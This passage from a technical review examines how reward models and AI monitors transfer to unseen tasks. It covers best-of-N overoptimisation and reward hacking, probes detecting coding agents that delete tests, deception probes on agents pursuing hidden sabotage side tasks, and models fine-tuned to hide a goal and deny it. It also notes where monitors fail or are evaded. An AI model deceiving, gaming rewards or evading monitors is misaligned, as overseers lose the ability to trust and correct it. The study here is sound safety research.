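Transfer also depends on how the reward model is trained. Xia and colleagues tested an implicit reward model, which has no scoring layer and computes reward from how much more probable an action is under the tuned model than under a reference model. It averaged 54.7 on the nine tasks, compared with 61.5 for the explicit kind. Lin and colleagues had found a similar gap with preference data in 2024. On new examples from the training dataset, the two kinds were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in over 90% of experiments, and the implicit model lost 3% of accuracy on average and 7% at most.

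### Verifiers and judges across domains

Reward models transfer more easily when they are given a reference answer. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier, a reward model that receives an expert's reference answer along with the response. They trained this 7-billion-parameter model to reproduce 160,000 verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model, on answers to school maths questions and college exam questions in dozens of subjects. They then used the verifier to reward another model during training on two question sets the verifier had never seen. That model scored 39.8% and 44.0%, compared with 29.4% and 33.9% when the reward came from a rule that checks whether the reference text appears in the response.

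When a verifier is given a reference answer, its task is nearly the same in law as in chemistry, because it judges whether the response matches the reference. Two large models, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o, agreed almost perfectly on such verdicts in maths and in the mixed subjects. The size of the verifier's advantage over a text-matching rule is less certain. Text matching is a weak baseline when reference answers run to several sentences, and the final grades came from Qwen2.5-72B, the model used to train the verifier. There is also no verifier trained on the new question sets to provide an upper bound.

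Reward models can fail almost completely to transfer when they have no reference answer to compare against. In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested existing reward models on pairs of long answers to encyclopaedic, scientific and medical questions. Four trained reward models averaged between 49% and 54% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. One of them was RM-R1, a generative reward model that writes out its reasoning before naming the better answer. Further training on 27,000 pairs of this kind raised its average from 54.2% to 68.0%, so the transfer gap was about 14 points.

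Reward models struggle on unseen tasks partly because they lack the knowledge to judge some answers, such as whether a medical claim is true. Hu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter reward model can use search tools to check claims, and it scored 91% on medical questions after training on them. However, they produced each pair of answers by having a model answer once with the source document and once without it, and they counted the first answer as better. Training on such pairs can teach a reward model to recognise the style of answers written from a document. Some strong models without tools scored far below chance on the medical pairs (33% for DeepSeek-V3.1), which suggests that the answer written without the document often looked better. On two general benchmarks outside its training domains, Hu and colleagues' model averaged 78.5%, about the same as a rival trained on 420,000 examples.

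Later work also reports modest transfer. *RM-OPD* (2026) trains a specialist judge for each of three domains and then distils the specialists into a single generative reward model. On chat, which was not one of the three domains, the distilled model scored 61.0%, compared with 59.4% for the model before this training and 58.1% for one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on the three domains mixed together. On creative writing, the distilled model was 5.3 points better than the mixed-domain model at picking the best of several candidates, but 2.8 points worse at comparing two.

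Some shortfalls are much smaller, but on tasks closer to the training data. *MemReward* (2026) describes a graph that links each new question to similar earlier ones and predicts its reward from theirs. On three benchmarks outside the graph's training data, language models trained with those predictions and 20% of the true labels came within 0.23 and 0.75 points of models trained with all the true labels. One of the three is a maths set, and the graph already contained other maths sets, so a new question would often have had similar ones there. The figures also measure the trained language models, not the predicted rewards, which could be wrong fairly often without lowering the scores much.

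In robotics, reward models score camera images by how close the robot is to its goal, and researchers can test transfer by leaving whole movements out of training. *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models* (2025) leaves out pressing a button, opening a drawer and opening a door, and removes every variant of the button task to prevent leakage. It then tests whether the model can identify which of two moments deserves the higher reward, and whether its scores rise over the course of an expert's demonstration. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) uses a harder test, in which a model that has only seen drawers being opened must reward closing one. The scene is the same but the goal is reversed, so a model that had only learned to reward open drawers would be wrong nearly every time. The paper describes this transfer as challenging, given its small dataset. *Generalizable Dense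 Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (2026) reports gains of up to 10 percentage points over earlier methods on two kinds of navigation that were missing from the robot's pretraining. These tasks were new to the robot's controller, so the result is better evidence of how useful the reward is than of how far it transfers.

### What benchmark scores predict

Few developers can run experiments like these for every reward model they might download, so most consult a benchmark. RewardBench, released in 2024, was the standard one for some time. It tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score. By early 2025, the best models scored above 95%.

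In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) showed that some of this accuracy was fragile. They altered RewardBench's items in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better, such as paraphrasing, adding typing errors or shortening the variable names in code. Accuracy fell for all kinds of models, in many cases to below chance. The clearest case is the maths items, in which the correct response always put its final answer in a typeset box and the wrong response always put it under a heading. Swapping the two formats could reduce accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

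They also trained a reward model with a penalty for scoring a text and its paraphrase differently. The penalty also helped against other alterations, which is a small example of transfer. On chat items, all the alterations lowered the standard model's accuracy by 15.3 points and the penalised model's by 7.9, though the penalised model was less accurate on the original items (90.5% against 93.6%). On safety items, the penalised model's accuracy also fell by less, but it was still lower than the standard model's after the alterations (73.1% against 75.3%).

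About 70% of the 1,865 prompts in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) are real users' questions that had not appeared in other benchmarks. The reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing would score 25%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The best model averaged 84.1%, but scored only 66.3% on judging whether a response obeys an exact instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u". The researchers also trained their own reward models and found that, on maths, the underlying language model mattered more than the preference data. Small reward models built on Qwen, which is good at maths, beat models ten times their size built on Llama.

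A reward model's benchmark rank predicts its usefulness better for some purposes than for others. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that reward models with higher scores on its benchmark were better at picking solutions to maths and coding problems. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, a higher RewardBench score went with worse results when the reward model was used in training. Malik and colleagues found that, across 113 reward models, the RewardBench 2 score correlated at 0.87 with how well the model chose among 16 answers on seven other benchmarks. The score was a much poorer guide to training results, particularly when the reward model and the model being trained had different origins.

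A correlation of 0.87 is high, but it comes from reward models with a wide range of scores, so it is less useful for choosing among the top five. The seven benchmarks are also familiar, covering maths, code, facts and instructions. Hu and colleagues' long answers are a less familiar test. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B did well on RewardBench 2, with 75.8%, but scored 49.5% on the long answers.

*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) ranked ten reward models substantially differently from RewardBench 2, though a few models placed high on both. The ten models scored answers to 1,000 rewritten prompts. For every two reward models, Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the better answer in each of the ten answer pairs on which they disagreed most. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came first, agreeing with Claude's choice 91.6% of the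 time. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model on RewardBench 2, came last with 24.9%.

That 24.9% is a win rate in disagreements with other reward models, not an ordinary accuracy. One model must lose each disagreement, so the ten figures average almost exactly 50%. The method can rank reward models but can't show whether any of them is good, and it ignores the many pairs on which they agree. It also relies on one judge, whose preferences may be closer to those of some reward models than others. The three newest Skywork models came seventh, ninth and tenth, so a single quirk in that family's training could explain much of the unexpected ranking. Still, the method needs no labels until the end, and someone with prompts from a new task could use it to find the few dozen pairs most worth having a person judge.

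### A sense of quality, or its usual companions

One possible explanation for these results is that reward models learn a general notion of a good response and apply it imperfectly across tasks. Another is that they learn features that accompany good responses on most tasks, such as fluency, a helpful manner and a conventional format.

A reward model trained on code should do well on US history whether it has learned what makes an answer good or only to favour the answer a competent person would probably write. Successful transfer therefore doesn't show which of these it has learned. Only tasks where quality doesn't coincide with the features that usually accompany it can separate the two, and the reward models mostly did badly on those. They favoured the bribed answer, lost a good part of their accuracy in maths when the formats were swapped, and could not distinguish a documented medical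 answer from an undocumented one.

However, researchers designed most of these tests to expose weaknesses in reward models, so the failures are not a representative sample of how reward models would perform on a new task. The medical failure may be due more to a lack of medical knowledge than to bad criteria for judging answers. AgentRM is the best evidence that a reward model can learn something general. It learned to score how promising a position is in shopping and chores, and this carried over to mazes, where polished prose doesn't help. But it may have learned something narrower, such as detecting when an agent is repeating itself or making no progress, which is a bad sign in almost any task.

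On balance the second account fits better, with the addition that the underlying language model often does represent the quality that matters, as the near-perfect scores after training on the target show. Training on the source task doesn't reliably teach the reward model to rely on that quality when an easier feature fits the source labels equally well. If that is right, how different a new task looks is a poor guide to the risk that the reward model will fail on it. A reward model trained on code may do well on history essays but badly on a coding task where the right response is to decline, to give a short and unimpressive answer, or to do something unconventional that the user has asked for.

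## Using a transferred reward model to select or train

Suppose a reward model ranks outputs on a new task perfectly, except that it gives the top score to a worthless 1% of them. About 2% of random pairs contain exactly one of these outputs, and the model ranks those pairs wrongly, so its accuracy on pairs is about 98%. Few transfer results are that good, but whether 98% is good enough depends on how hard developers search for high scores.

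### Reporting an average and picking a winner

Reporting a model's average score on the new task is the least demanding use. If scores run from 0 to 1, the fault raises the average by at most 0.01. Comparing two models is also safe if both produce the faulty outputs at about the same rate. Comparison is less safe when a team trains twenty versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest average, because the team is then already searching for high scores.

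In best-of-N selection, a model produces $N$ outputs for a prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. If the reward model scores outputs with a particular fault above all others, and each output independently has probability $p$ of having that fault, the selected output is faulty with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, which rises with $N$.

| Faulty outputs | Accuracy on pairs | Best-of-5 | Best-of-16 | Best-of-64 | Best-of-512 |
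|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.0% | 4.9% | 14.9% | 47.4% | 99.4% |
| 3% | 94.2% | 14.1% | 38.6% | 85.8% | about 100% |

The second row could describe the same reward model on a slightly less familiar task. Its accuracy on pairs is only four points lower, but best-of-64 returns a worthless output on most prompts. AgentRM's gains on unseen tasks came from choosing among five attempts, so they are weak evidence that choosing among 64 would help.

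The table assumes that the fault is spread evenly over prompts. If the fault instead affects half the outputs on 2% of prompts and none elsewhere, the overall rate is still 1%, but best-of-64 fails on only about 2% of prompts. Faults spread thinly over many prompts cause the most failures, and a small labelled sample can easily miss them.

Selection also needs a different kind of accuracy from reporting. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. When it chose among four answers, its improvement over a random pick was 21% of a perfect judge's. As with a pooled AUROC, most of the overall agreement came from differences between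 prompts, which don't help to choose an answer.

Part of the problem was that the judge gave tied scores in about two thirds of comparisons between answers to the same prompt. When asked to compare two answers directly, it achieved 61% of the possible improvement in best-of-2, up from 21%. However, the test pairs included 500 very easy ones, and the gain did not appear in all of Landesberg's best-of-4 tests.

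### When more candidates give worse answers

As the number of candidates $N$ grows, the real quality of the chosen answer can rise at first and then fall, because there are also more chances to pick a faulty answer. This is called overoptimisation. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), a small Llama model answered each problem up to 512 times and a reward model chose among the answers. On the maths set GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. On BigBench-Hard, a harder set from outside maths, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. One wrong answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long, worked step by step, and ignored the required format.

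Optimising against a reward model with a low average error can still lead to high regret, meaning a large loss of true reward compared with the best available choice. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) calls this error-regret mismatch.

A simple version of the argument assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the reward model's error is averaged over the outputs of some ordinary model. Suppose this ordinary model produces a worthless output $y$ with probability $D(y)=\varepsilon$, and the reward model scores $y$ as 1 and every other output correctly. The average error is then only $\varepsilon$. But an optimiser that finds the highest score will always produce $y$, and if another output is worth nearly 1, the regret is nearly 1.

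A low enough error does rule this out. The error on any single output can't exceed $\varepsilon/D(y)$, because otherwise that output alone would push the average above $\varepsilon$. If every output has a probability of at least $d$, the optimiser overrates its choice by at most $\varepsilon/d$ and underrates the best output by at most the same amount, so

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{d}.$$

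With 100 equally likely answers and an average error of 0.001, the regret is at most 0.2. But a particular paragraph of free text may have a probability below $10^{-30}$, and no real reward model has an average error that small.

Reward-model errors can affect best-of-N only if they fall on outputs that appear among its $N$ samples. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves a lower bound on regret by placing the error on an output with a probability of about $3/N$, which best-of-N samples at least 95% of the time. Here $\varepsilon$ is the root-mean-square error, so an error confined to a fraction $1/N$ of outputs can be as large as $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$. The regret in the constructed case is at least about $0.17\,\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$.

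Growth with $\sqrt{N}$ is a worst case. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) assumes that large errors are about as rare as in a normal distribution, and its upper bound on regret grows only with $\sqrt{\log N}$. Going from 5 candidates to 512 doubles that bound, whereas $\sqrt{N}$ grows tenfold. A shortcut that reliably earns the top score is closer to the worst case, and average accuracy on a new task doesn't show whether such a shortcut exists.

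### Training on the scores

Reinforcement learning searches even harder than best-of-n sampling, because it changes the model that produces the outputs. If an output occurs once in a million samples, a best-of-64 draw has about a 1 in 16,000 chance of including it. In reinforcement learning, once that output has been sampled, training can make it more likely in later samples.

The usual safeguard is to penalise the trained model $\pi$ for moving away from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training then maximises

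$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score, KL measures how far the two models' output distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution has $\pi(y\mid x)$ proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}$, so each extra point of score multiplies an output's odds by $e^{1/\beta}$.

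Suppose the faulty 1% score one point above everything else. At the optimum, they make up 2.7% of outputs if $\beta$ is 1, 60% if it is 0.2, and 99.6% if it is 0.1. Real runs usually stop before the optimum. A stronger penalty (a larger $\beta$) limits both the damage and the benefit, because it treats a rare excellent output and a rare faulty one alike if their scores are equal. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) also cites work showing that training can still lead to reward hacking when very large scoring errors are fairly common.

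According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), benchmark scores are a poor guide to training results partly because benchmarks test a reward model on a fixed set of outputs, while training applies it to whatever the current model produces.

Malik and colleagues trained one language model with 17 different reward models. Besides the problem with different origins, they found that results dropped sharply when the reward model had learned from different prompts than those used to train the language model. Without either mismatch, reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 gave similarly good results. Weakening the penalty by lowering $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.0325 did not close the gap caused by different origins, but a stronger penalty might have helped.

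Training with a reward model that transfers imperfectly can still help. Lin and colleagues ran two rounds of training on new prompts, starting from a small model that beat GPT-4's answers 10.1% of the time. The rate rose to 13.9% with an explicit reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit kind, which transfers slightly worse. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that a reward model's scores in its weaker domains predicted training results better than its average score did, perhaps because training can exploit any weak domain. Wong and colleagues found that training against a monitor can also teach the model to evade detection.

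### Rewards that the agent never sees

Reinforcement learning normally assumes that the agent sees a reward after every action. In a monitored Markov decision process, the agent sees only some of the rewards, but all of them count towards its return. A learned reward model has to estimate the unseen rewards, much as a transferred reward model has to score tasks that nobody has labelled.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, studied this kind of transfer with a simulated robot that waters plants on a 10 × 10 grid. The robot earns a point for watering a dry plant and loses one for watering a wet plant, but it sees these rewards only in the left half of the grid. A reward model trained there led it to water correctly in both halves. This worked because the same reward rule applied in both halves, though nothing the robot had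 observed ruled out a different rule on the right.

The researchers then put cacti in the right half only, where watering one subtracts a point. The robot extended the reward for watering plants to the cacti, watering them about as often as the ordinary plants even though its input encoded cacti differently.

Many reward models can fit the familiar data and still differ on new situations. *Learning to Be Cautious* (2021) introduced an approach based on this fact. To make the robot more cautious, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models on the same observations from different random starting points. The method repeatedly draws $N$ of these models and improves the robot's behaviour according to the average rating from the $k$ that rate it worst.

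The researchers tested this in a garden with several unfamiliar kinds of plant in the right half. With a single reward model, the robot watered one of these kinds an average of 4.0 times per episode. Using the worst five of ten reward models cut the average to a fifth of that, and the robot watered ordinary plants in the right half 17% more often. Using only the worst one of ten gave nearly the same result.

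The average of 4.0 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 8.0. The test also measures how often the robot watered unfamiliar plants, not whether it should have. This garden had cacti in the left half too, so the result doesn't show that caution would have saved the cacti in the earlier experiment. If all 500 reward models had made the same wrong guess about cacti, the robot would have had no reason to be cautious.

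Stronger guarantees exist for environments small enough for an algorithm to list every state. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) show in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* that their algorithm converges to the behaviour with the best worst-case result, even if some rewards never become visible. Language tasks have far too many states for an algorithm to list.

### Ensembles and conservative scores

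Developers of language models use smaller ensembles. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three ways to combine the scores: take their average, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of their variance from the average.

Averaging reward models reduces only the errors they don't share. As with repeated runs of one task, $J$ reward models with correlated errors therefore help less than $J$ independent ones. If their errors are equally large and have an average correlation of $\rho$, the models are equivalent to $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$ independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, five models are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and adding more never brings the equivalent above two. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent models.

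Disagreement between reward models can't reveal an error they all share. If every model overrates long answers by two points, the scores are the same as if long answers really were two points better. Only outside evidence, such as human labels or a test of correctness, can distinguish the two cases. Reward models trained on the same source tasks are likely to share errors on a new task, so their agreement there is weak evidence that they are right.

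Afrin and Shihab used panels of reward models to choose among 32 answers that a very weak model wrote to each of 120 grade-school maths problems. When five reward models' scores were averaged, the panel picked a correct answer 10.0% of the time. Five-member panels did 2.8 percentage points better than single reward models (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). None of the other ways they tried of combining scores, including taking the lowest score and penalising disagreement, was reliably better than the plain average.

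Yu and colleagues penalise unfamiliar answers without using an ensemble. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers to GSM8K problems, and use its prediction error $\alpha$ as a measure of unfamiliarity. They then subtract a penalty from the reward model's score $\hat r$ to get $\hat r-\lambda\alpha$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Selecting from 512 candidates with this new score raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1% on GSM8K and from 1.7% to 11.0% on BigBench-Hard.

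On BigBench-Hard, however, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model gave 22.1%. The penalty had transferred, but using the reward model made the choice worse. Some of the gain may come from favouring answers in the required format. On a task where the best answer is unusual, the same penalty would lower that answer's score.

### How much search the evidence supports

It is sensible to limit search against the reward model to the hardest level at which someone has checked the results on the target task. For reporting scores, it is enough to label a random sample of outputs from each model being compared and confirm that the reward model's average error is small and similar for all of them.

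Developers who use a reward model for best-of-N should check the outputs it picks. They can take 60 varied prompts from the target task, generate 64 outputs for each, and label only the one the reward model picks for each prompt. If all 60 picks are good, the rate of bad picks is probably below 5%, since a 5% rate would produce 60 good picks less than 5% of the time. Getting the same assurance from randomly chosen outputs would take about 3,800 labels, because the reward model might pick a faulty output whenever one appears among the 64, so the fault would have to occur in fewer than 1 in 1,200 outputs.

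Passing that check is a reasonable condition for starting reinforcement learning, but no result from before training is enough to justify a long run. Developers need to keep labelling the current model's outputs on the target task, and to stop if the reward model's scores rise while labelled quality doesn't. If nobody can label outputs from the target task, good results on other held-out tasks support rough reporting and perhaps best-of-5 selection, but not training.

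## Monitors on unseen tasks, and the training data that helps

A monitor checks for one specified kind of misbehaviour, so it should transfer more easily than a reward model if that misbehaviour looks similar on the new task. Researchers have tested monitors on cases ranging from a new programming problem to a new kind of lie.

### From new problems to new kinds of deception

Jiang and colleagues trained monitors on 133,009 runs of 375 programming-contest problems and tested them on 40,552 runs of 315 unseen problems. This is near transfer, because the agent, the tools and the kinds of shortcut were the same in both sets. Their monitor reads activations the agent has already computed while writing its code. One component scores every token and averages the eight highest scores, so a few suspicious tokens can affect the result even in a long program. The full monitor combines this component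 with other readings of the activations and simple features of the final files. It reached a within-problem AUROC of 0.997 and added 8 milliseconds of computing time.

The choice of labels strongly affected how well monitors detected attempted shortcuts. Jiang and colleagues compared labels that count every attempted shortcut with labels that count only those that fooled the grader. For example, if an agent deletes a failing test but another test still fails, only the first kind of label counts it. On problems with editable tests, monitors trained on successful shortcuts recognised new successes well, with AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.99. The same monitors scored between 0.13 and 0.65 at telling attempts from honest runs, and a score of 0.13 means that most attempts ranked below honest runs. Monitors trained on all attempts scored 0.96 to 1.00 on the same comparison.

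The likely reason is that labels based on success count failed attempts to edit tests as good examples. This could do even more harm on a new task, because an attempt to delete a test looks much the same on every task, but whether a shortcut works depends on each task's grader.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested transfer to new tasks with their failure monitor for robots. It uses a linear probe on the activations of the model that controls the robot. From successful demonstrations, the probe learns to estimate how much of the task remains, which is $1-t/T$ at step $t$ of a demonstration lasting $T$ steps. The monitor then compares the probe's estimate $\hat\zeta_t$ with the amount that should remain in a run of average length $\mu_T$:

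$$s_t = \hat\zeta_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu_T}\right).$$

If successful runs take 200 steps on average, half the task should remain at step 100. An estimate that 0.8 of the task remains at that point gives a score of 0.3 (0.8 − 0.5), which means the robot is well behind schedule. The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

In the test on a real robot arm, the researchers trained the probe on three of six tasks and tested it on the other three, repeating this for all 20 possible splits. Each task had 20 test runs, half of them failures. The figures below are AUROCs for telling failed moments from successful ones.

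| Task | Probe trained on all six tasks | Task unseen by the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Putting a knife in a bowl | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Picking up one of two stacked utensils | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Moving an open candy bag | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Moving an open coffee bag | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Pouring coffee beans | 0.26 | 0.84 |

The average on unseen tasks was 0.81, higher than the 0.78 that Bhardwaj and colleagues report for a probe trained on all six. But the six figures in the first column average only 0.72, so the 0.78 is probably a different kind of average. Nearly all of the apparent benefit of not having seen a task comes from the coffee beans task, where the score rises from 0.26 to 0.84. With ten failed runs per task, that jump is better treated as a sign of noise than as an improvement. The other five tasks average 0.81 when the probe has trained on them and 0.80 when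 it hasn't, so the transfer gap is very small. However, these tasks were new only to the probe. The control model had trained on all six, and its activations might be less informative on a task that was new to it too.

A larger test in simulation, with 600 runs, helps to explain why the probe transfers. Its AUROC for whole runs was 0.909 when it had trained on all the tasks and 0.900 on unseen ones. A rival monitor, which flags activations unlike those in successful training runs, fell from 0.904 to 0.634. On a new task, every run looks unusual, whether or not it is failing, whereas falling behind schedule is a bad sign on most tasks. (The rival's drop was smaller on the real arm.)

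Transfer to new kinds of deception is much worse. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained linear probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, using about 200 simple statements of fact. The model processed each statement twice, once after being told to be honest and once after being told to deceive, and the probes learned to tell the two cases apart. They then tested the probes on ten datasets in which the model deceived in other ways, such as lying to protect an employer or hiding what it could do.

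Probes trained with the standard pair of instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single pair, chosen on a small sample from three of the datasets, reached 0.721. Choosing the best deception-specific probe separately for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. Probes trained directly on the target dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the activations contained the information the probes needed. Even the best choice for each dataset left a transfer gap of about 0.2.

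In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found even larger gaps with the newer Gemma 3 family. On the 27-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on plain factual lies was almost perfect at detecting other lies of that kind, but it scored 0.46 on deceptive role-play and 0.15 on answers that contradicted what the model believed. A score of 0.15 is worse than guessing, because the probe usually ranked the honest answer as the more deceptive one.

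### FIBS: one probe, 28 families of falsehoods

*Telling FIBS* tests whether a large and varied dataset can make a probe transfer further. The dataset, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families that differ in topic or format. Labelling deception would have required judging what the model intended, so the researchers labelled *knowing falsehoods* instead.

A transcript contains a knowing falsehood for a model $M$ if its final response asserts at least one statement $s$ that the model believes to be false, written

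$$\mathrm{Bel}_M(\neg s \mid C),$$

where $C$ is everything that comes before the response. A true but misleading statement doesn't count. A true statement that the model believes to be false does.

The researchers accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something: the context clearly establishes the fact, for example in the result of a tool call; the model gives a different answer once a pressure to lie is removed from the prompt; or the model's training required it to learn the fact. When the context establishes the fact, the falsehood is *contextual*. Its label is the same for every model, so researchers can use one dataset to train probes for many models. FIBS relies on contextual falsehoods and on facts so well known that any competent model will know them. The researchers call the remaining cases *introspective*, because nobody can label them from the transcript alone.

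About three quarters of the rows come from existing datasets, with an extra question such as "Did you answer accurately?" added. Both the first answer and the reply to this question can be honest or deceptive. After a lie, "Yes" is a second lie and "No" is an honest admission, so a probe can't do well just by detecting that something dishonest happened earlier. Another 18% of the rows are from families in which models produced falsehoods themselves, in deception games, under instructions or pressure, or after a long transcript of disreputable behaviour. The rest are special cases, such as an assistant misreporting an earlier tool result. Half of all rows are falsehoods, no family has more than 8,000 rows, and the researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

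They trained four designs of probe, each using activations from six layers of the model.

| Probe | What it reads | How it scores |
|---|---|---|
| LinearEnsemble | The last token | A logistic regression for each layer, averaged over the layers that trained well |
| MLPEnsemble | The last token | The same, but with a small neural network for each layer |
| EFC | All tokens of the final question and answer | Compresses the six layers at each token, then classifies the averages and how the compressed values vary together |
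| Axial | All tokens of the final question and answer | A small transformer that combines information across tokens and then across layers |

To use a falsehood detector to monitor actions, the researchers interrupt the agent's transcript after each tool call with a question, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They fill in the answer themselves. If the agent has been sabotaging the task, "No" is false. The monitor's score is the difference between the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". Suppose a transcript about computer security raises both scores by 0.3 because the topic resembles some of the lies in the training data. The difference stays the same, so the topic alone doesn't cause an alarm.

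The main tests used agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, instructions to carry out a hidden side task. SHADE-Arena supplied 14 scenarios and 700 runs, and BashArena supplied 628 main tasks and 3,140 runs. A language-model judge marked the step where work on the side task began. The monitor had to distinguish that step and all later ones from the earlier steps and from the steps of honest runs.

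| AUROC | Best probe | Best text monitor reading actions only |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| BashArena | 98.0% | 97.6% |

The differences in AUROC are small, and on SHADE-Arena the probes were ahead on only two of the three largest models. The probes' advantage is clearer at a 1% false positive rate. On Qwen3.5-397B, the EFC probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor built on Kimi K3 (both are large open models). The probes also take far less compute to run.

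The researchers withheld the agent's reasoning from the text monitors because future models may not reason in readable text. Providers' filters also blocked many of the requests to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, so those monitors did worse than the best open ones. The results therefore don't show that probes beat the best text monitor a developer could build.

For BashArena, the researchers also needed a more specific question, "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?", because the general question about unrequested actions caused false positives on its long runs. They could ask this because they knew what the misbehaviour would be. Fitting the question to BashArena also makes the benchmark a slightly less independent test of transfer. The wording affected small models most. On SHADE-Arena, changing the question moved a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen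 model, but by no more than 0.06 on Qwen models of 9 billion parameters or more.

For probes on the three largest models, performance on SHADE-Arena kept rising as the training data grew from about 3,000 rows to the full set of 152,980. More complex probe designs didn't always help. On most of the larger models, the four probes scored within 0.05 of each other, but on Kimi K3 the EFC and axial probes scored 0.98, the MLPEnsemble 0.94 and the LinearEnsemble 0.89.

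The probes also detected some false statements models made about themselves. Eight models were fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The probes' AUROC at separating false denials from true ones was above 90% for five models, 81% and 83% for two, and 63% for the last. A much simpler baseline, which asks the model whether it lied and compares how likely it is to admit it with how likely it is to deny it, did about as well. Its median AUROC was 91.3%, against 90.8% for the axial probe.

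One of the eight models had learned to promote a fictional cloud provider only to enterprise customers. The probes caught 94% of its false denials to those customers, but flagged 2% of its denials to free-tier users, with whom it behaved normally. The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different persona for free-tier users, one that may not "believe" it has the goal. Such a probe could miss a hidden goal if someone tests the model in a setting where it behaves normally.

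### Choosing the training data

The FIBS experiments don't show whether a developer should collect more kinds of deception or more examples of each kind, because every smaller training set in the scaling test included all 28 families, with the same number of rows from each. A test could separate the two by keeping the total at 28,000 rows and comparing 1,000 rows from each of 28 families with 7,000 rows from each of four.

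Indirect evidence favours training probes on more kinds of lie over adding more data of the same kind. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens used. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. The figures for Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model from Meta, were 71.0% and 4.5%. These shares depend on how different the instructions were from each other, but they suggest that adding new subject matter to the same type of lie does little. Similarly, about 1,200 training examples, half of them deceptive, were enough for Kumar's probe to score nearly perfectly on factual lies, but it still failed on other kinds.

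#### The model's own runs or borrowed ones

Developers can train a probe on text that the monitored model wrote or on text from elsewhere. Text from elsewhere is easier to get, especially for serious misbehaviour that the model has never shown. But a model's activations may differ between reading someone else's lie and producing its own. Jiang and colleagues note that earlier work on probes trained with another model's runs raises doubts about whether such probes keep working as the agent changes.

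FIBS is good evidence that training a probe on runs borrowed from other models can be enough. Of the models probed, Qwen3.5-122B had written 3% of the training rows, Nemotron-3 Super had written 0.7%, and the others had written none. The probes still worked on sabotage that the agents carried out themselves. The inserted question probably helps, because it gives the probe a scripted question and answer to read, like those in about three quarters of its training rows. A probe that reads activations while the agent writes its code might depend more on training with the agent's own runs. *Telling FIBS* doesn't compare these probes with any trained on the agents' own sabotage, so we don't know how much performance is lost by using borrowed runs.

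Mixing the two sources can create a new shortcut. If a model wrote all the lies in a dataset and the honest answers came from elsewhere, a probe could learn to recognise the model's writing rather than the lies. The FIBS researchers therefore added borrowed rows to the families that contained models' own falsehoods.

Jiang and colleagues trained their monitor only on their agent's own runs, then used its score as a penalty in reinforcement learning. The penalty reduced the share of passing solutions that cheated from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the monitor continued to detect shortcuts accurately as the agent changed during training. An agent's early runs can therefore remain useful for training a monitor for later versions, at least on the same kind of problem.

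#### Synthetic runs

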